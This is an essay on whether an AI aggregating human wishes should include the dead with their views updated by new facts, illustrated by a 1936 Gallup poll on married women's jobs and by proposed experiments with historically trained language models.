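Arbital discusses an extreme case of raw wishes, in which the ancient Greeks tell a superintelligence to aim for glorious deaths in battle. Arbital argues that the Greeks should have given the AI a way to recognise moral improvement, such as a change of mind prompted by new facts or arguments.

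How closely the updated dead would resemble us depends on how the AI updates them. It could teach an ancient Greek soldier modern medicine and history and let him hear the arguments against war, while leaving the rest of his character alone. Or it could model him as if he had grown up in Athens today. The second method would probably make him resemble living Athenians, but only because the AI had replaced his upbringing with theirs. Arbital's examples fit the first method better.

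Under the first method, a wish can persist after the false belief that accompanied it is corrected. In Yudkowsky's story, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. His desire to be like such a being would grow stronger even after he learned that celestial beings are a myth.

Including the dead could also change the result even if, after updating, they held no views that are new to us. Suppose one in five of 8 billion living people hold some view, and three in five of 100 billion dead people would hold it after updating. If everyone counted equally, this minority view among the living would have 57% support overall.

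### Married women's jobs in 1936

In 1936 the pollster George Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of a married woman having a paid job if her husband could support her. Yakura and colleagues adapted this question for their experiment. About four in five people disapproved. (Gallup's early samples included too few women and Black southerners, so the true figure may have been different.)

Millions of people were out of work at the time. The table lists three common arguments against wives having jobs and what might be left of each after an update.

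| Argument | What the person could learn | What might survive |
|---|---|---|
| She takes a job from a man with a family to feed | Men and women mostly did different jobs, and the number of jobs isn't fixed | Scarce jobs should go first to households that need them |
| Her children will suffer | On average, children whose mothers work do about as well as others | A parent at home is still a good thing |
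| A wife's duty is to her home | No fact settles this | The belief itself, unless an argument changes it |

Using the raw answers would count about 80% of these people as opposed to wives having jobs, partly because they were mistaken about employment and children. Many of them might also have had no objection once the Depression ended and jobs were no longer scarce, so their wish may no longer apply.

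Updating changes the first argument a great deal. The principle that survives applies equally to a man with a rich wife, so someone who accepted it would have to object to his job too, or find another reason to treat wives differently. The belief about a wife's duty could survive every factual correction. But some living people share it, so counting the dead, with their views updated, would give it more weight without adding a new value.

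By the late 1990s, about four in five Americans approved of wives working. Younger people had replaced many of those who answered in 1936, but older generations had also changed their minds. We can't tell how much of this change came from learning facts, because those who lived long enough to change their minds had also watched their neighbours and daughters take jobs. So it doesn't show that updating the wishes of the dead would make them agree with us.

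### What would show that the updated dead still differ from us?

The AI's method of updating could be tested on people who lived long enough to change their minds. Yakura and colleagues propose training a historical model further on one person's writings up to a certain date, then comparing its output with what that person wrote later. Researchers could tell the model about a discovery the person learned of after that date and see whether it predicted how their views changed. If it failed with people whose later views we can check, we would have little reason to trust it with people who died before learning of a discovery.

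Yakura and colleagues also suggest training two versions of a 1930 model further towards 1950, one with material about the Second World War and one without. A similar experiment could help to separate the effects of facts from those of social influence. One version would receive only later science and statistics, and the other would also receive later novels, sermons and newspaper columns. If only the second stopped producing arguments against wives' jobs, that would suggest that facts alone weren't enough to change the view, and that the dead might still hold it after learning those facts.

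Texts that contain facts but no values would be hard to find. Even a table of employment figures usually reflects a decision to count paid work but not housework. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that the version without the war also couldn't be checked against any real history.

For comparison, Levine and colleagues have built a "modern twin" of Talkie, which has the same design but was trained on text from the web. Researchers could give both models the same facts and arguments. If their answers still differed, whatever order the facts came in, the difference would probably come from the texts they were trained on. The evidence about the dead would be stronger if models trained separately on wills, sermons and court testimony all showed the same difference. A difference that appeared only in the model trained on library books might just reflect the views of the people who wrote them.
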